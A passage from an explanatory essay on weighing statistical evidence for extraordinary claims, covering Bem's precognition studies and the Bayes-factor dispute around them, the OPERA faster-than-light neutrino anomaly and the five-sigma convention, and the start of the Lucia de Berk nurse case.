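| 5 | Prefer the unpleasant picture that will flash up later | 100 | 0.22 | 0.014 |
| 6 | The same, and avoid the erotic picture that will flash up | 150 | 0.15 and 0.14 | 0.037 and 0.039 |
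| 7 | Avoid the picture that will become boring | 200 | 0.09 | 0.096 |
| 8 | Recall the words they will practise later | 100 | 0.19 | 0.029 |
| 9 | The same, with more practice | 50 | 0.42 | 0.002 |

The effect size is the average departure from chance divided by the standard deviation across participants. Psychologists call 0.5 a medium effect and 0.8 a large one, so most of these effects are small. The p-values include only departures in the direction Bem predicted. If they included departures in both directions, the eighth experiment would just miss the 5% level, leaving seven successes out of nine. The combined result of the experiments is 6.66 standard deviations from chance, which exceeds the five-sigma standard used in particle physics.

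Bem accepted that critics could demand extraordinary evidence as long as nobody had a theory of how precognition might work. He objected only to rejecting all such evidence in advance. He cited a 1979 survey in which 34% of psychologists called telepathy and similar phenomena impossible, compared with 2% of professors in other fields. If those psychologists meant "impossible" literally, their prior probability was zero, and no experiment could have changed their minds.

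### How many chances did the claim have?

The journal published a critique by four psychologists at the University of Amsterdam, *Why Psychologists Must Change the Way They Analyze Their Data* (Wagenmakers, Wetzels and colleagues, 2011). Its first objection was that Bem had explored his data as well as testing predictions. The first experiment included erotic, neutral, negative, positive and romantic pictures, and only the erotic ones seemed to show precognition. If the positive pictures had done so instead, Bem might have offered a different explanation. In the fifth experiment he analysed women and men separately, although he wrote that earlier research showed no consistent sex difference in psychic ability.

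Extra analyses weaken the evidence because they make a success more likely when the claim is false. Bem chose his sample size to give an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.25. With a 5% chance of a false success, one planned test would have a likelihood ratio of 80 to 5, or 16. If a success with any of five kinds of picture would have counted, and the five tests were independent, the chance of at least one false success would be about 23% and the likelihood ratio would fall below 4. The p-value for the erotic pictures is the same whether or not Bem would have reported the others.

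The critics quoted Bem's advice that students examine data from every angle and "go on a fishing expedition". They had no objection to this kind of exploration, provided that researchers disclose it and then test what they find on new data. More damagingly, in a 2017 interview quoted by Replication Index (2018), Bem described his past experiments as rhetorical devices and said he "never really worried about" whether they would replicate.

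In his defence, Bem had reported some failed pilot work and offered other laboratories his software so that they could repeat the experiments. In *Must Psychologists Change the Way They Analyze Their Data?*, he and the statisticians Jessica Utts and Wesley Johnson also pointed out that four of the nine experiments were replications of others in the set. That paper is mostly about the critics' other main complaint.

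### Bayes factors from 0.6 to 13,669

Wagenmakers and colleagues also argued that Bem's p-values overstated his evidence, so they calculated Bayes factors. They averaged over the possible effect sizes using a standard default, the Cauchy distribution, which is centred on zero and gives a lot of probability to very large effects. On this assumption, the ninth experiment favoured precognition by almost 6 to 1, and the seventh favoured chance by nearly 8 to 1. Six of the ten tests they examined gave ratios below 3 to 1 in either direction, which they called anecdotal evidence.

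Bem and colleagues answered that the critics' default curve was absurd for this subject. It gave a 57% probability to effect sizes of 0.8 or more, and 6% to effect sizes above 10. If psychic abilities were that strong, people would notice them without statistics. Bem's group substituted a bell curve with a 90% probability that the effect size was below 0.5, based on typical results in psychology and in earlier psychic research. Multiplying the nine Bayes factors then gave 13,669 in favour of precognition, compared with 0.63, slightly in favour of chance, under the critics' curve.

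Neither number depends on the prior odds on precognition. The two results differ by a factor of more than 20,000 because the two sides assumed different effect sizes. Under the wide curve, precognition would produce mostly huge effects, so small ones counted against it. Changing the shape of the curve mattered much less, since a Cauchy curve that also had 90% of its probability below 0.5 still gave 1,964.

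Bem's side had the stronger argument on this point. Wagenmakers and colleagues said they did not feel qualified to make more specific assumptions, but a default prior is also an assumption. *Why Bayesian Psychologists Should Change the Way They Use the Bayes Factor* uses the statistician L. J. Savage's phrase to describe the general fault as making "the Bayesian omelet without breaking the Bayesian egg".

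Bem and colleagues also cite the psychologists Jeffrey Rouder and Richard Morey, who criticised the Amsterdam analysis for judging the experiments one at a time. Rouder and Morey gave a hypothetical example of four experiments, each with 100 participants and a true effect size of 0.2. Multiplying the four Bayes factors favoured no effect by more than 10 to 1, but pooling the data favoured an effect by 54 to 1. Multiplying fails because the experiments share one unknown effect size. After the first experiment, a Bayesian should already expect a small effect in the second, but multiplying the factors starts each experiment from the original wide curve. Bem and colleagues also multiplied to get their figure of 13,669, so it has the same fault. Wrongly assuming independence makes the evidence here look weaker than it is, which is unusual.

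Rouder and Morey assumed one common effect across experiments. They left out experiments 5 to 7, because it was unclear which direction the effect should take, and put back the failures with non-erotic pictures from the first experiment. Their Bayes factors for precognition were 1.57 with erotic material, 3.23 with neutral material and about 40 with non-erotic emotional material. They called 40 noteworthy, but a reader who began at a million to one against precognition would still be at 25,000 to one against.

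### When a significant result favours the null hypothesis

A wide assumption about effect size can weaken a significant result or even turn it into evidence for chance. Suppose someone guesses a million coin tosses and gets 501,000 right. The p-value is about 4.6%, so a tester using the 5% level rejects the hypothesis of pure guessing.

Now suppose the rival claim is that the person has some ability of unknown size, so that every hit rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely. Every possible number of hits is then equally likely too, and the probability of exactly 501,000 is about 1 in a million. Under pure guessing, that probability is about 1 in 9,300, which makes the result about 108 times as likely as it is under the rival claim.

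With 10,000 guesses and 5,100 hits, the p-value is almost the same but the ratio is only about 11. The more guesses there are, the more strongly a result that just reaches the 5% level favours the null hypothesis. Statisticians call this the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox, after Harold Jeffreys and Dennis Lindley. Lindley published on it in 1957.

Both calculations are correct. The p-value shows that 501,000 hits would be somewhat unusual for a pure guesser. But that score would be far more unusual for someone whose hit rate could be anything, because such a person would probably have scored much further from 50%, such as 30% or 80%, and the Bayes factor takes this into account. If the claim had been that the hit rate was between 50% and 50.2%, the same 501,000 hits would have favoured it over guessing by about 4 to 1.

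Lovric (2025), in *The Bayes factor reversal paradox*, proved that this kind of reversal is always possible in a standard model, without needing an enormous sample. Take n measurements with bell-shaped error and a standard deviation of 1. The null hypothesis says that the true average is zero. The claim says that it differs from zero by an amount drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation τ. Let z be the observed average's distance from zero in standard errors, and let k be n times τ squared. Then

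Bayes factor for the null = √(1 + k) × exp(−z²k / (2(1 + k)))

The square root raises the Bayes factor when the claim spreads its predictions widely, and it grows without limit as τ increases. The exponential lowers the factor when the claim fits the data better than the null does, but only by a limited amount. When τ is zero, the claim is the same as the null and the factor is 1. If z is above 1, the exponential has the larger effect at first, so the factor drops below 1 and favours the claim. As τ keeps increasing, the square root eventually has the larger effect, and the factor rises back above 1. Any result that reaches the 5% level has a z of at least 1.96, so someone can always make the factor favour the null instead of the claim by choosing a wide enough curve.

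In Lovric's example, 50 measurements give a z of 2. The Bayes factor also depends on τ, the spread of effect sizes the analyst expects if the claim is true. Setting τ at 0.8 gives a Bayes factor of 0.83, and setting it at 1.5 gives 1.47. Values below 1 favour the claim and values above 1 favour the null, so two analysts can draw opposite conclusions from the same data. Lovric concludes that Bayes factors are less objective than their promoters say, because everyone at least agrees on the p-value.

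The proof is right, but in practice the problem mostly affects weak results. With a factor of either 0.83 or 1.47, the data barely help decide the question. When z is 3 and there are 50 measurements, reversing the verdict would require a τ of almost 13, which few people would defend. Under the same formula, a result with a z of 2 cannot favour the claim by more than about 2.2 to 1, whatever τ is chosen. A result that barely passes the usual significance threshold is therefore weak evidence for any claim of this kind, but careless assumptions can make it look like strong evidence for the null.

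### Working backwards to the prior

Readers who disagree about prior odds can still use a Bayes factor by working out which prior would justify a given conclusion, as with the critic who demanded a ratio of 190,000. *Reverse-Bayes methods for evidence assessment and research synthesis* (Held, Matthews and colleagues, 2021) traces the idea to the statistician I. J. Good, who applied it to extrasensory perception in 1950.

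Good imagined someone guessing random digits. If psychic power guarantees success, each correct guess is ten times as likely with it as without it, so 20 correct guesses in a row have a likelihood ratio of 10²⁰. Anyone who would still think psychic power less likely than not must have started with odds below 1 to 10²⁰. A critic can do this exercise before seeing any data to find a prior that he could not have stated directly.

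The table does the same for Bem's experiments. Its last two columns give the prior odds on precognition that a reader would need to end up 95% sure that it exists or that it doesn't.

| Effects assumed if precognition is real | Bayes factor for precognition | To become 95% sure of precognition, start at | To remain 95% sure there is none, start at or below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide Cauchy curve of Wagenmakers and colleagues | 0.63 | 30 to 1 | 1 to 12 |
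| One shared effect (Rouder and Morey, emotional material) | 40 | 1 to 2 | 1 to 760 |
| Narrow Cauchy curve, 90% below 0.5 | 1,964 | 1 to 100 | 1 to 37,000 |
| Bell curve of Bem and colleagues, 90% below 0.5 | 13,669 | 1 to 720 | 1 to 260,000 |

Bem and colleagues used this method against their critics. They calculated that a sceptic would need a prior probability for precognition of 1 in 100 million or lower to stay about 95% sure that it did not exist, which they considered very strong initial scepticism. Their figure is lower than the table's because they assumed that precognition would produce effects in one direction only, which fitted the data better.

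Wagenmakers and colleagues were far more sceptical than that. As an illustration, they used a prior of 10 to the power of −20. They gave reasons for a very low prior, though not for that exact figure. Nobody had proposed a mechanism, and natural selection should have favoured such a useful ability. The fact that casinos make money also counts against precognition. A gambler who started with €100, bet €10 at a time and predicted red or black as well as Bem's students predicted erotic pictures would have a 48.6% chance of reaching €1 million before going broke.

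Casino profits are good evidence against a general ability to see the future, but weaker evidence against an ability that works only on erotic pictures. Such a narrow ability seems improbable for other reasons. None of these arguments comes close to justifying a prior probability with 20 zeros, but a reader with a much less extreme prior could still be unconvinced by a ratio of 13,669.

A version of the method also works for a single experiment, without giving any special probability to an effect of exactly zero. Held and colleagues describe how to find the most open-minded sceptic who would still be unconvinced by a significant result. For Bem's first experiment, that sceptic would have been 95% sure beforehand that the true hit rate lay between about 47% and 53%. After seeing the data, the sceptic's 95% interval would still just include 50%. A reader who thinks the original range is too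 generous to precognition has no reason to be convinced by the 53.1% hit rate.

### Mrs Stewart and the limit that error sets

The calculations so far assume that precognition and chance are the only possible explanations. The physicist E. T. Jaynes dropped that assumption when he analyzed a much more striking result in *Mrs Stewart's telepathic powers*, part of his textbook on probability theory.

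In tests that Soal and Bateman described in 1954, Gloria Stewart tried to identify cards by telepathy, with a one-in-five chance of being right each time. Guessing would have given her about 7,420 correct answers in 37,100 trials, with a standard deviation of 77. She got 9,410, nearly 26 standard deviations above chance. Those results are about 10^136 times as likely if her success rate was 25.4% as they are if she was guessing. Jaynes put his prior for extrasensory perception at 1 in 10 billion, which a ratio that large would far outweigh.

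Jaynes still did not believe that Mrs Stewart was telepathic. Someone might have kept the records badly or left out her bad days, she might have used a small mirror, or the experimenters might have invented the whole thing. He called all of these "deception", whether or not anyone meant to deceive. Each could produce a score of 9,410 about as easily as telepathy could, and he considered each more probable.

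Jaynes's argument limits the likelihood ratio, just as the possibility of a shared source did for Babbage's witnesses to a resurrection. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of an undetected error or deception that would produce data like these, the probability of the data without telepathy is at least 1 in 1,000. The data therefore cannot multiply the odds of telepathy by more than about 1,000, however many cards Mrs Stewart guesses correctly. Jaynes's prior of 1 in 10 billion would rise only to about 1 in 10 million.

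Once the subject's score is too high to be chance, a still higher score would not help the case for telepathy, because it leaves the comparison between telepathy and deception unchanged. Jaynes concluded that sensational results are self-defeating, because they mostly persuade readers that something went wrong. He added that later investigators found further evidence of deception in these experiments.

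The limit also applies to the evidence that Bem's critics said could convince them. Wagenmakers and colleagues said that if about 2,000 people showed an effect like the one in Bem's first experiment, the Bayes factor would be roughly 10²⁴, enough to overcome even their illustrative prior. They specified that the experiment would have to be entirely confirmatory and carried out with the utmost care, but no one can be sure of that to one part in 10²⁴. With a 1 in 1,000 chance of a hidden flaw, the experiment would leave their odds at about 1 to 10¹⁷. Seven such experiments could bring the odds to 10 to 1 in favour, if their possible flaws were independent.

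Bem acknowledged in his paper that a reader with a low prior might reasonably suspect "some unknown flaw or artifact" before believing in psychic powers, so he kept his procedures and statistics simple. But the most likely flaw was in the choice of which analyses to run and report, and simple statistics do not rule that out. If there was even a 1 in 20 chance that such choices would produce a set of results like his without precognition, his data could multiply the odds of precognition by at most 20, not by 13,669.

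This reasoning could become an excuse for ignoring everything, as Truzzi feared when critics presumed fraud. But researchers can act to reduce a probability of error, unlike a presumption of fraud. Jaynes once met similar disbelief over a new method for analysing signals. Colleagues would have believed a 50% improvement in resolution, but he and a student reported one of several orders of magnitude, and people took them for charlatans. They gave away the program so that doubters could try it on their own data, and the doubters were persuaded.

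### The replications

Ritchie, Wiseman and French (2012), in *Failing the Future*, used Bem's software in three preregistered attempts to repeat his experiment on recalling words. They found no effect across 150 participants (combined p = 0.83). FORRT's *Feeling the future*, an entry in an online record of replications, lists eight attempts to repeat Bem's work, of which seven failed and one had mixed results. One of the failures was by Galak and colleagues, who ran the recall procedure seven times with 3,289 people.

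Bem and three co-authors replied with a meta-analysis of 90 experiments, which estimated a true effect of 0.20, close to his original average of 0.22. Galak's group had combined all the attempts to repeat the recall experiments and found an effect of 0.04, which they could not distinguish from zero. In Center for Open Science's *Bem is Back* (2014), a sceptic recalls colleagues asking whether such overwhelming statistics had changed his opinion. They had not, and Jaynes's argument shows why that can be reasonable. Combining ninety experiments reduces the role of luck, but if researchers analysed the data selectively in many of them, adding more experiments does not remove that bias. Wagenmakers and colleagues quote a critic of psychic research, George Price, who wrote in 1955 that a thousand experiments would not impress him but "just one good experiment" would.

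The Transparent Psi Project repeated Bem's first experiment. Kekecs, Palfi and colleagues (2023), in *Raising the value of research studies in psychological science*, asked 15 proponents and 14 opponents of Bem's interpretation to agree on the design. Bem took part. The software sent each result to a public archive that kept every version of the data, so that nobody could quietly drop a bad session. The researchers also recorded trial sessions on video and brought in outside auditors. Participants guessed correctly 49.89% of the time.

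Both sides had approved the design beforehand, so believers could not easily blame the failure on hostile or incompetent experimenters, and sceptics would have found a success just as hard to dismiss. The precautions made error less likely, which raised the limit on how far a positive result could have moved the odds.

Walleczek, von Stillfried and colleagues (2025), in *Metascientific replication project with the advanced meta-experimental protocol*, then repeated the test online in three studies with 26,483 participants. The first study found no precognition. One of its Bayes factors favoured chance by 159 to 1. That calculation used the range of effect sizes that Bem, Utts and Johnson had proposed, so the result did not depend on the disputed wide curve.

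But the hit rate in the main part of that study was 49.48%, slightly below chance. The researchers wondered whether people might be avoiding the erotic pictures, so they preregistered that hypothesis and ran a second study. The hit rate over 127,000 trials was 49.65% (p = 0.013), so an effect first found by exploring the data had passed a large test planned in advance. The effect did not appear in a third study of 217,800 trials, where the hit rate was 50.07%.

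A tester using a fixed 5% significance threshold would have rejected chance after the second study. A Bayesian's conclusion would have depended on which hit rates the claim predicted. The second result was about 11 times as likely at the first study's rate of 49.48% as at exactly 50%. But if every hit rate had been considered equally likely, the same result would have favoured chance by about 13 to 1, an example of the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox. The third study strongly favoured chance under either assumption. Its result was about 8,000 times as likely at 50% as at 49.61%, the average of the first two studies. Walleczek and colleagues think a false positive is the most plausible explanation for the second study, though they have not found a cause.

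### Should journals publish such claims?

Wagenmakers and the psychologist Richard Shiffrin later disagreed over how journals should treat extraordinary claims. An editor only has to decide whether other researchers should see the evidence, not whether the claim is true. The argument for a higher bar is that many readers take publication as a sign that experts accept the result. Space and reviewers' time are also limited, and most strange findings will turn out to be wrong.

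The argument for using the same bar for every claim is stronger if readers update linearly, because they need to see weak evidence as well as strong, and failures as well as successes, to add it all up. An editor who rejects findings for being implausible has already applied a prior, so readers who apply their own prior to what remains will count the implausibility twice. An editor who prints a surprising success but rejects the dull failures that follow also misleads readers, but in the claim's favour.

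In 2011 Wagenmakers and colleagues wrote that Bem had followed the accepted rules and presented more studies than journals usually required. They did not ask journals to keep out research on unlikely phenomena, but they said scientists would accept partly exploratory work more readily when the claim was plausible. They advised anyone hoping to convince sceptics of psychic powers to register the analysis in advance and work with a sceptic.

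Bem's paper was almost certainly wrong about precognition, but publishing it turned out to be useful. If ordinary methods could produce eight successes in nine tests of precognition, they could also produce positive results for false claims that nobody found strange. His results therefore raised the probability that psychologists' methods were too lax much more than they raised the probability of precognition, because lax methods had a far higher prior probability. *International initiatives to enhance awareness and uptake of open research in psychology*, a 2025 review, counts the paper among the events that set off the reform of psychology in the 2010s.

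One of those reforms, called registered reports, avoids much of the dispute about publication because a journal reviews a study's design and decides whether to publish it before anyone knows the results. Kekecs and colleagues note that the *European Journal of Parapsychology* was already using an early version in the 1970s.

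## Neutrinos that seemed faster than light

Particle physicists require far stronger statistical evidence than psychologists do before announcing a discovery. In September 2011, an experiment in Italy exceeded that standard with measurements that appeared to show neutrinos, particles that pass through rock almost undisturbed, travelling faster than light. Hardly any particle physicists believed the result, which would contradict Einstein's theory of relativity.

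### Sixty nanoseconds early

The experiment, OPERA, was a detector in the underground Gran Sasso laboratory, about 730 km from CERN, near Geneva. Physicists had built it to observe neutrinos changing from one type into another, but they could also use it to measure their speed. CERN fired protons at a graphite target, producing particles that decayed into neutrinos. Some of these neutrinos travelled through the Earth's crust and reached the detector about 2.4 milliseconds later.

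Nobody could time an individual neutrino, because each burst of protons lasted 10,500 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) and any proton in it might have produced the neutrino. In *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector*, Adam, Agafonova and colleagues (2011) instead compared the shape of the bursts with the arrival times of 16,111 neutrinos and calculated the time shift that made the two match best. They synchronised the clocks at both ends by satellite and measured the distance to within 20 cm. The neutrinos arrived 60.7 nanoseconds sooner than light would have, so they seemed to be about 25 parts per million faster.

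The team estimated a statistical error of 6.9 nanoseconds, which came from the limited number of neutrinos and would shrink with more data. It also estimated a systematic error of 7.4 nanoseconds for faults that affect every neutrino alike, such as a wrong figure for the delay in a cable. The combined uncertainty was about 10.1 nanoseconds, which put the result 6.0 standard deviations (six sigma) from the speed of light. If the team had judged its errors correctly, an arrival this early would happen by chance about once in a billion experiments.

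The announcement was cautious. CERN (2011) said the result "appears to indicate" that neutrinos travelled faster than light, and that other experiments would have to measure the effect before anyone could refute or establish it. OPERA's physicists called it an anomaly and deliberately offered no theoretical interpretation.

### The loose cable

Many critics suspected that the error came from matching neutrinos to long bursts, so OPERA tested that first. For two weeks that autumn, CERN sent bursts only 3 nanoseconds long, which let the team match each neutrino to its own burst. Twenty neutrinos arrived an average of about 62 nanoseconds early.

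In December the team re-measured the delay in the 8.3 km optical fibre that carried the time from the surface to the underground clock, and found it was 73 nanoseconds longer than in 2006 and 2007. By February they had traced the difference to a badly connected cable. Too little light was reaching the clock's receiver, so it responded late, which made the clock run late and the neutrinos seem early. A second fault, an oscillator that ran slightly fast, had hidden part of the effect. After correcting both, Adam and colleagues found that the neutrinos arrived 6.5 nanoseconds earlier than light would have, with a statistical error of 7.4 nanoseconds and a systematic error of about 8, which is consistent with the speed of light.

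ICARUS, a neighbouring experiment with its own timing system, had meanwhile timed seven neutrinos from the short bursts and found nothing unusual. In June 2012 CERN reported that all four experiments at Gran Sasso, including OPERA, now measured neutrino speeds consistent with the speed of light.

### Why five sigmas?

By convention, particle physicists claim a discovery only at five sigma. This means a p-value of at most 0.000000287, or a chance of at most about 1 in 3.5 million that a fluctuation in the known background would produce a signal at least as strong.

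*The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics* (Grosso, Rodríguez-Benítez and Lyons, 2026) traces the argument for the five-sigma standard to a survey of claimed particles that Arthur Rosenfeld published in 1968. Physicists then searched for new particles by looking for bumps in graphs, and Rosenfeld estimated that they were examining at least 100,000 potential bumps a year. At that rate, chance alone would produce several four-sigma bumps a year, but a five-sigma bump only about once in 35 years. The physicist Luis Alvarez described a computer program that hid an experimenter's real graph among a hundred simulated ones containing no particle. The first experimenter to try it picked two of the simulated graphs as significant and dismissed his own.

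Physicists can now correct for the number of places searched within one analysis. In the 2012 discovery of the Higgs boson, one of the two teams had a bump of 5.9 sigma, which fell to 5.1 after allowing for all the masses at which a bump might have appeared. Counting all the searches that other physicists were running is much harder, and the wide margin is partly meant to cover them.

Lyons (2013), in *Discovering the Significance of 5σ*, lists three more reasons. First, many three- and four-sigma effects have vanished with more data, though he adds that somebody should check whether five-sigma claims fail less often. Second, physicists may underestimate their systematic errors. If those errors dominate and are twice as large as stated, five sigmas become 2.5 and the p-value rises about 20,000-fold. Third, physicists want stronger evidence for claims they find improbable, which he calls the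 "subconscious Bayes' factor". *Statistical Issues in Neutrino Physics Analyses* (2016) describes this last reason as a numerical version of Sagan's maxim.

Some of these reasons apply to OPERA much more than others. It was measuring one quantity, so it had little chance of turning up a fluke by searching in many places. But its result was very sensitive to systematic error and contradicted one of the best-tested theories in physics.

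### Lyons's sliding scale

Because of such differences, Lyons proposed that the required number of sigmas vary from one search to another. The table gives some of his suggestions. The last column adds the largest likelihood ratio a result of that size could give if its errors followed a bell curve. This ratio is e raised to half the square of the number of sigmas.

| Search | Surprise | Impact | Other places to look | Systematic error a concern | Sigmas required | Largest likelihood ratio |
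|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top quarks produced singly | No | Low | None | No | 3 | 90 |
| Anomaly in the muon's magnetism | Yes | High | None | Yes | 4 | 3,000 |
| Higgs boson | Medium | Very high | Mass | Medium | 5 | 270,000 |
| Gravitational waves | No | High | Enormous | Yes | 7 | 44 billion |
| Supersymmetric particles | Yes | Very high | Very large | Yes | 7 | 44 billion |
| Neutrinos faster than light | Enormous | Enormous | None | Yes | Over 8 | Over 79 trillion |

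Lyons's scale adjusts the required evidence to the claim, in a form that working scientists might use. Established theory predicted that top quarks could appear singly, so the scale requires only three sigma for that claim. It would have required more than OPERA's six sigma for faster-than-light neutrinos, although the usual threshold is five. Lyons published the scale after OPERA had found its loose cable, so rejecting that result by the scale's standard doesn't test the scale. He offered the numbers to start a discussion, not as rigid rules.

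Cousins (2013), in *The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics*, doubts that experienced physicists ever applied the five-sigma threshold automatically. He thinks they informally weigh their prior beliefs and the consequences of error. Thirteen years later, Grosso and colleagues still describe five sigmas as the convention, but note that physicists often accept three as "evidence" for a process that theory already predicts. They call this distinction ultimately Bayesian.

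### What more sigmas cannot do

A result that passes a strict p-value threshold may still not favour the claim, because of the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox. Lyons gives a simplified example in which the background should produce one event and a new particle would raise the total to 10. Physicists observe 10 events. The result is beyond five sigma, and the likelihood ratio favours the particle by more than a million to one. They then run the experiment ten times as long, so the background should produce 10 events and the particle would raise the total to 100. This time they observe 31 events, which is again just beyond five sigma, but the likelihood ratio favours the background by about 120 million to one.

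Systematic error is a more serious problem for the OPERA case, because five sigmas rule out little except chance. The original analysis allowed for an error of 1 nanosecond in the fibre delay, but the delay was wrong by 73 nanoseconds. About 17 times as many neutrinos would have reduced the statistical error enough to take the same 60.7-nanosecond result past eight sigmas, even with the cable still loose. A uniform eight-sigma threshold would therefore have delayed the false result without preventing it. As *Reproducibility and Replication of Experimental Particle Physics Results* (2020) points out, an unrecognised systematic error can produce a false discovery at any significance.

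Cousins has suggested a more useful test for such experiments, which is to ask how much larger the systematic errors would have to be to bring a result down to five sigmas, and whether that is plausible. OPERA's systematic error would have to be about 10 nanoseconds instead of 7.4. An error of that size would have seemed plausible to anyone who knew how many cables and clocks the measurement depended on.

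The sliding scale also combines considerations that call for different responses. Lyons rated gravitational waves as unsurprising and supersymmetric particles as surprising, yet both need seven sigma. The reader can't tell how much of that threshold reflects disbelief and how much the number of places to look. A Bayesian would state the disbelief as a prior and account for the search and possible experimental faults when calculating the likelihood ratio. A claim's impact would affect how careful to be about announcing it, but not its probability.

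The scale still has some merit, because physicists who would never agree on the prior odds of supersymmetry might agree to require seven sigmas, and journals need some way to decide whether to print the word "discovery". Lyons considered dropping the threshold and just reporting p-values, but he expected people to keep wanting a yes or a no.

### What to believe on 23 September

A physicist who applied a fixed five-sigma bar would have rejected the null hypothesis on the day of the announcement. In a narrow sense this would have been correct, because something other than chance had made the neutrinos look early, but it would have been a mistake to conclude that the cause was their speed.

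Using Lyons's threshold, the physicist would have kept the null hypothesis. A Bayesian would also have doubted the result. In *Phenomenology of Philosophy of Science*, Amelino-Camelia (2012) recalls that physicists put the odds against OPERA at about ten thousand to one. By his rough estimate, only one in a thousand shocking experimental results survives scrutiny. The remaining factor of ten came from evidence against this particular result.

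Some of that evidence came from a supernova seen in 1987, about 168,000 light years away. Neutrinos travelling at the speed OPERA measured would have arrived about four years before the supernova's light, but they did not. The supernova's neutrinos had far less energy than OPERA's, so both measurements could be right if speed rose with energy in some peculiar way. But a claim that needs such an extra assumption is less probable than one that doesn't.

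Amelino-Camelia's figure already reflects OPERA's result, because it is based on how often shocking results hold up. Multiplying it by the likelihood ratio for six sigmas would count the same evidence twice. We can instead work backwards from it to the prior odds. Suppose there was a 1 in 100 chance of an undetected fault that would produce a result like this. As with Mrs Stewart's card guesses, that chance limits the likelihood ratio, here to about 100. Someone who ended up at odds of 1 to 10,000 must have started at about 1 to a million.

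The two physicists would therefore have agreed that the result was probably wrong, as they should when a sliding bar matches a Bayesian's prior. But the Bayesian would have become a hundred times less sceptical, while the physicist using the sliding bar would have kept the same verdict. The same difference applies to an earlier American experiment, MINOS, which had measured neutrinos at 51 parts per million above the speed of light, with an uncertainty of 29. That is under two sigma, so it met none of these bars. Taken at face value, though, the measurement was about three times as likely if neutrinos travelled at the speed OPERA reported as if they travelled at the speed of light.

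OPERA's short bursts also show how easily one can overcount evidence. If only statistical error is considered, the twenty neutrinos arrived about 17 standard errors early. But the same faulty system timed them, so they were evidence only against a mistake in matching neutrinos to bursts. If that mistake had accounted for half the probability of error, ruling it out would have only doubled the odds on faster-than-light neutrinos, from 1:10,000 to 1:5,000.

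### How much was it worth spending to find out?

Both physicists would have wanted someone to check. The burden-of-proof tradition allows for this, and Rosenfeld wrote that a bump below about five sigmas was "only a call for a repeat of the experiment". But a verdict of "not established" doesn't help anyone decide how much to spend on the repeat.

Suppose a conclusive check costs €100,000. At odds of 1 to 10,000, the chance of a discovery would alone justify that cost if the discovery were worth a billion euros. At odds of 1 to 10 million, the discovery would have to be worth a trillion. Two physicists with these odds would both keep the null hypothesis under Lyons's scale, but they could still disagree a thousandfold about how much to spend on the check. To settle that disagreement, they would have to state their probabilities, which the scale doesn't require.

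Theorists spent a lot of time on the anomaly. Amelino-Camelia counts more than 200 papers about it in six months. He explains that many physicists would rather have one chance in ten thousand of contributing to a major discovery than be certain of doing sound but marginal work. That may have been a reasonable bet for each of them, but it was less attractive for physics as a whole, because the papers that assumed the neutrinos were faster than light would all fail if the result was wrong.

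Checking for faults was a better use of effort, since a fault was by far the most likely explanation. The short bursts required a beam about 60 times weaker than usual for two weeks, which took time from OPERA's main work, whereas re-measuring a fibre needed no beam. In November 2011, before OPERA found its fault, *Challenges Confronting Superluminal Neutrino Models* (2011) proposed a check of this kind for MINOS, whose largest uncertainty was the delay in an optical cable. Measuring that delay accurately would have made six years of existing data more precise.

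OPERA's physicists later used existing data to work out when the fault had occurred. Particles from cosmic rays sometimes crossed OPERA and then another detector 160 metres away. The difference between the two detection times shifted abruptly in August 2008 and shifted back in December 2011, when someone reconnected the cable. The discrepancy had been in the records for three years before the announcement.

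## Nurses accused of murder on statistical evidence

OPERA's physicists had good evidence that something other than chance made their neutrinos look early, but the cause was a loose cable. Criminal courts can face the same problem when a nurse is on duty for an unusual number of deaths. A statistician may show that coincidence is a poor explanation without showing that the nurse killed anyone. A Dutch court heard that an innocent nurse had one chance in 342 million of witnessing as many emergencies as Lucia de Berk did. She spent more than six years in prison for murder before another court acquitted her.

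### The shifts of Lucia de Berk

De Berk worked at the Juliana Children's Hospital in The Hague, where colleagues gossiped about her troubled childhood and striking personality. When a child in her care died suddenly in 2001, hospital officials reviewed her past shifts and found other deaths and resuscitations they now thought suspicious. Investigators then found more at the Red Cross Hospital, where she had worked earlier.

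The prosecutor asked Henk Elffers, a law psychologist trained in mathematics, whether this could be a coincidence. The first four rows of the table give his data, as reported in *Elementary Statistics on Trial (the case of Lucia de Berk)* (Gill, Groeneboom and de Jong, 2010). An incident is a death or a resuscitation.

| | Children's hospital | Red Cross, ward 41 | Red Cross, ward 42 |
|---|---|---|---|
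| All shifts | 1,029 | 366 | 339 |
| De Berk's shifts | 142 | 1 | 58 |
| All incidents | 8 | 5 | 14 |
| Incidents in her shifts | 8 | 1 | 5 |
| Chance of at least that many | 1 in 9 million | 1 in 73 | 1 in 14 |

Elffers assumed that every shift carried the same risk of an incident and that incidents were independent. Under these assumptions, the eight incidents at the children's hospital fell on eight shifts drawn at random from 1,029, of which de Berk worked 142. The chance that the first shift drawn was hers is 142/1,029, the chance that the second was hers too is 141/1,028, and so on. Multiplying all eight fractions gives a chance of about 1 in 9 million that every incident fell on one of her shifts.

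Because this cluster had first drawn suspicion to de Berk, Elffers multiplied the chance by 27, the number of nurses on the ward, which raised it to 1 in 335,000. He then multiplied the results for the three wards together and got 1 in 342 million. In March 2003 the court sentenced de Berk to life in prison.

### From 1 in 342 million to 1 in 49

Two of the authors of Meester, Collins and colleagues (2008), *On the (ab)use of statistics in the legal case*, had testified for the defence. Their paper explains why multiplying the three results was a mistake. A nurse with a perfectly ordinary record has about an even chance of matching or exceeding it in any one ward. If she works in 20 wards, multiplying gives her a figure of about 1 in a million, though nothing unusual has happened. A standard method devised by the statistician Ronald Fisher allows for the number of results multiplied. Applied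 to Elffers's three, it gives about 1 in 1.6 million. (Gill, Fenton and Lagnado (2021), in *Statistical Issues in Serial Killer Nurse Cases*, put the corrected figure at 1 in a thousand, but Elffers's own numbers do not produce it.)

The correction for 27 nurses was also arbitrary. If Elffers had corrected for 27,000 nurses nationwide who might have come under suspicion in the same way, he would have got 1 in 335 for the children's hospital instead of 1 in 335,000. Meester and colleagues avoided choosing a number of nurses by leaving out the hospital where the suspicion arose. For the two Red Cross wards, they calculated a chance of 1 in 260 with the wards combined and 1 in 45 with them treated separately.

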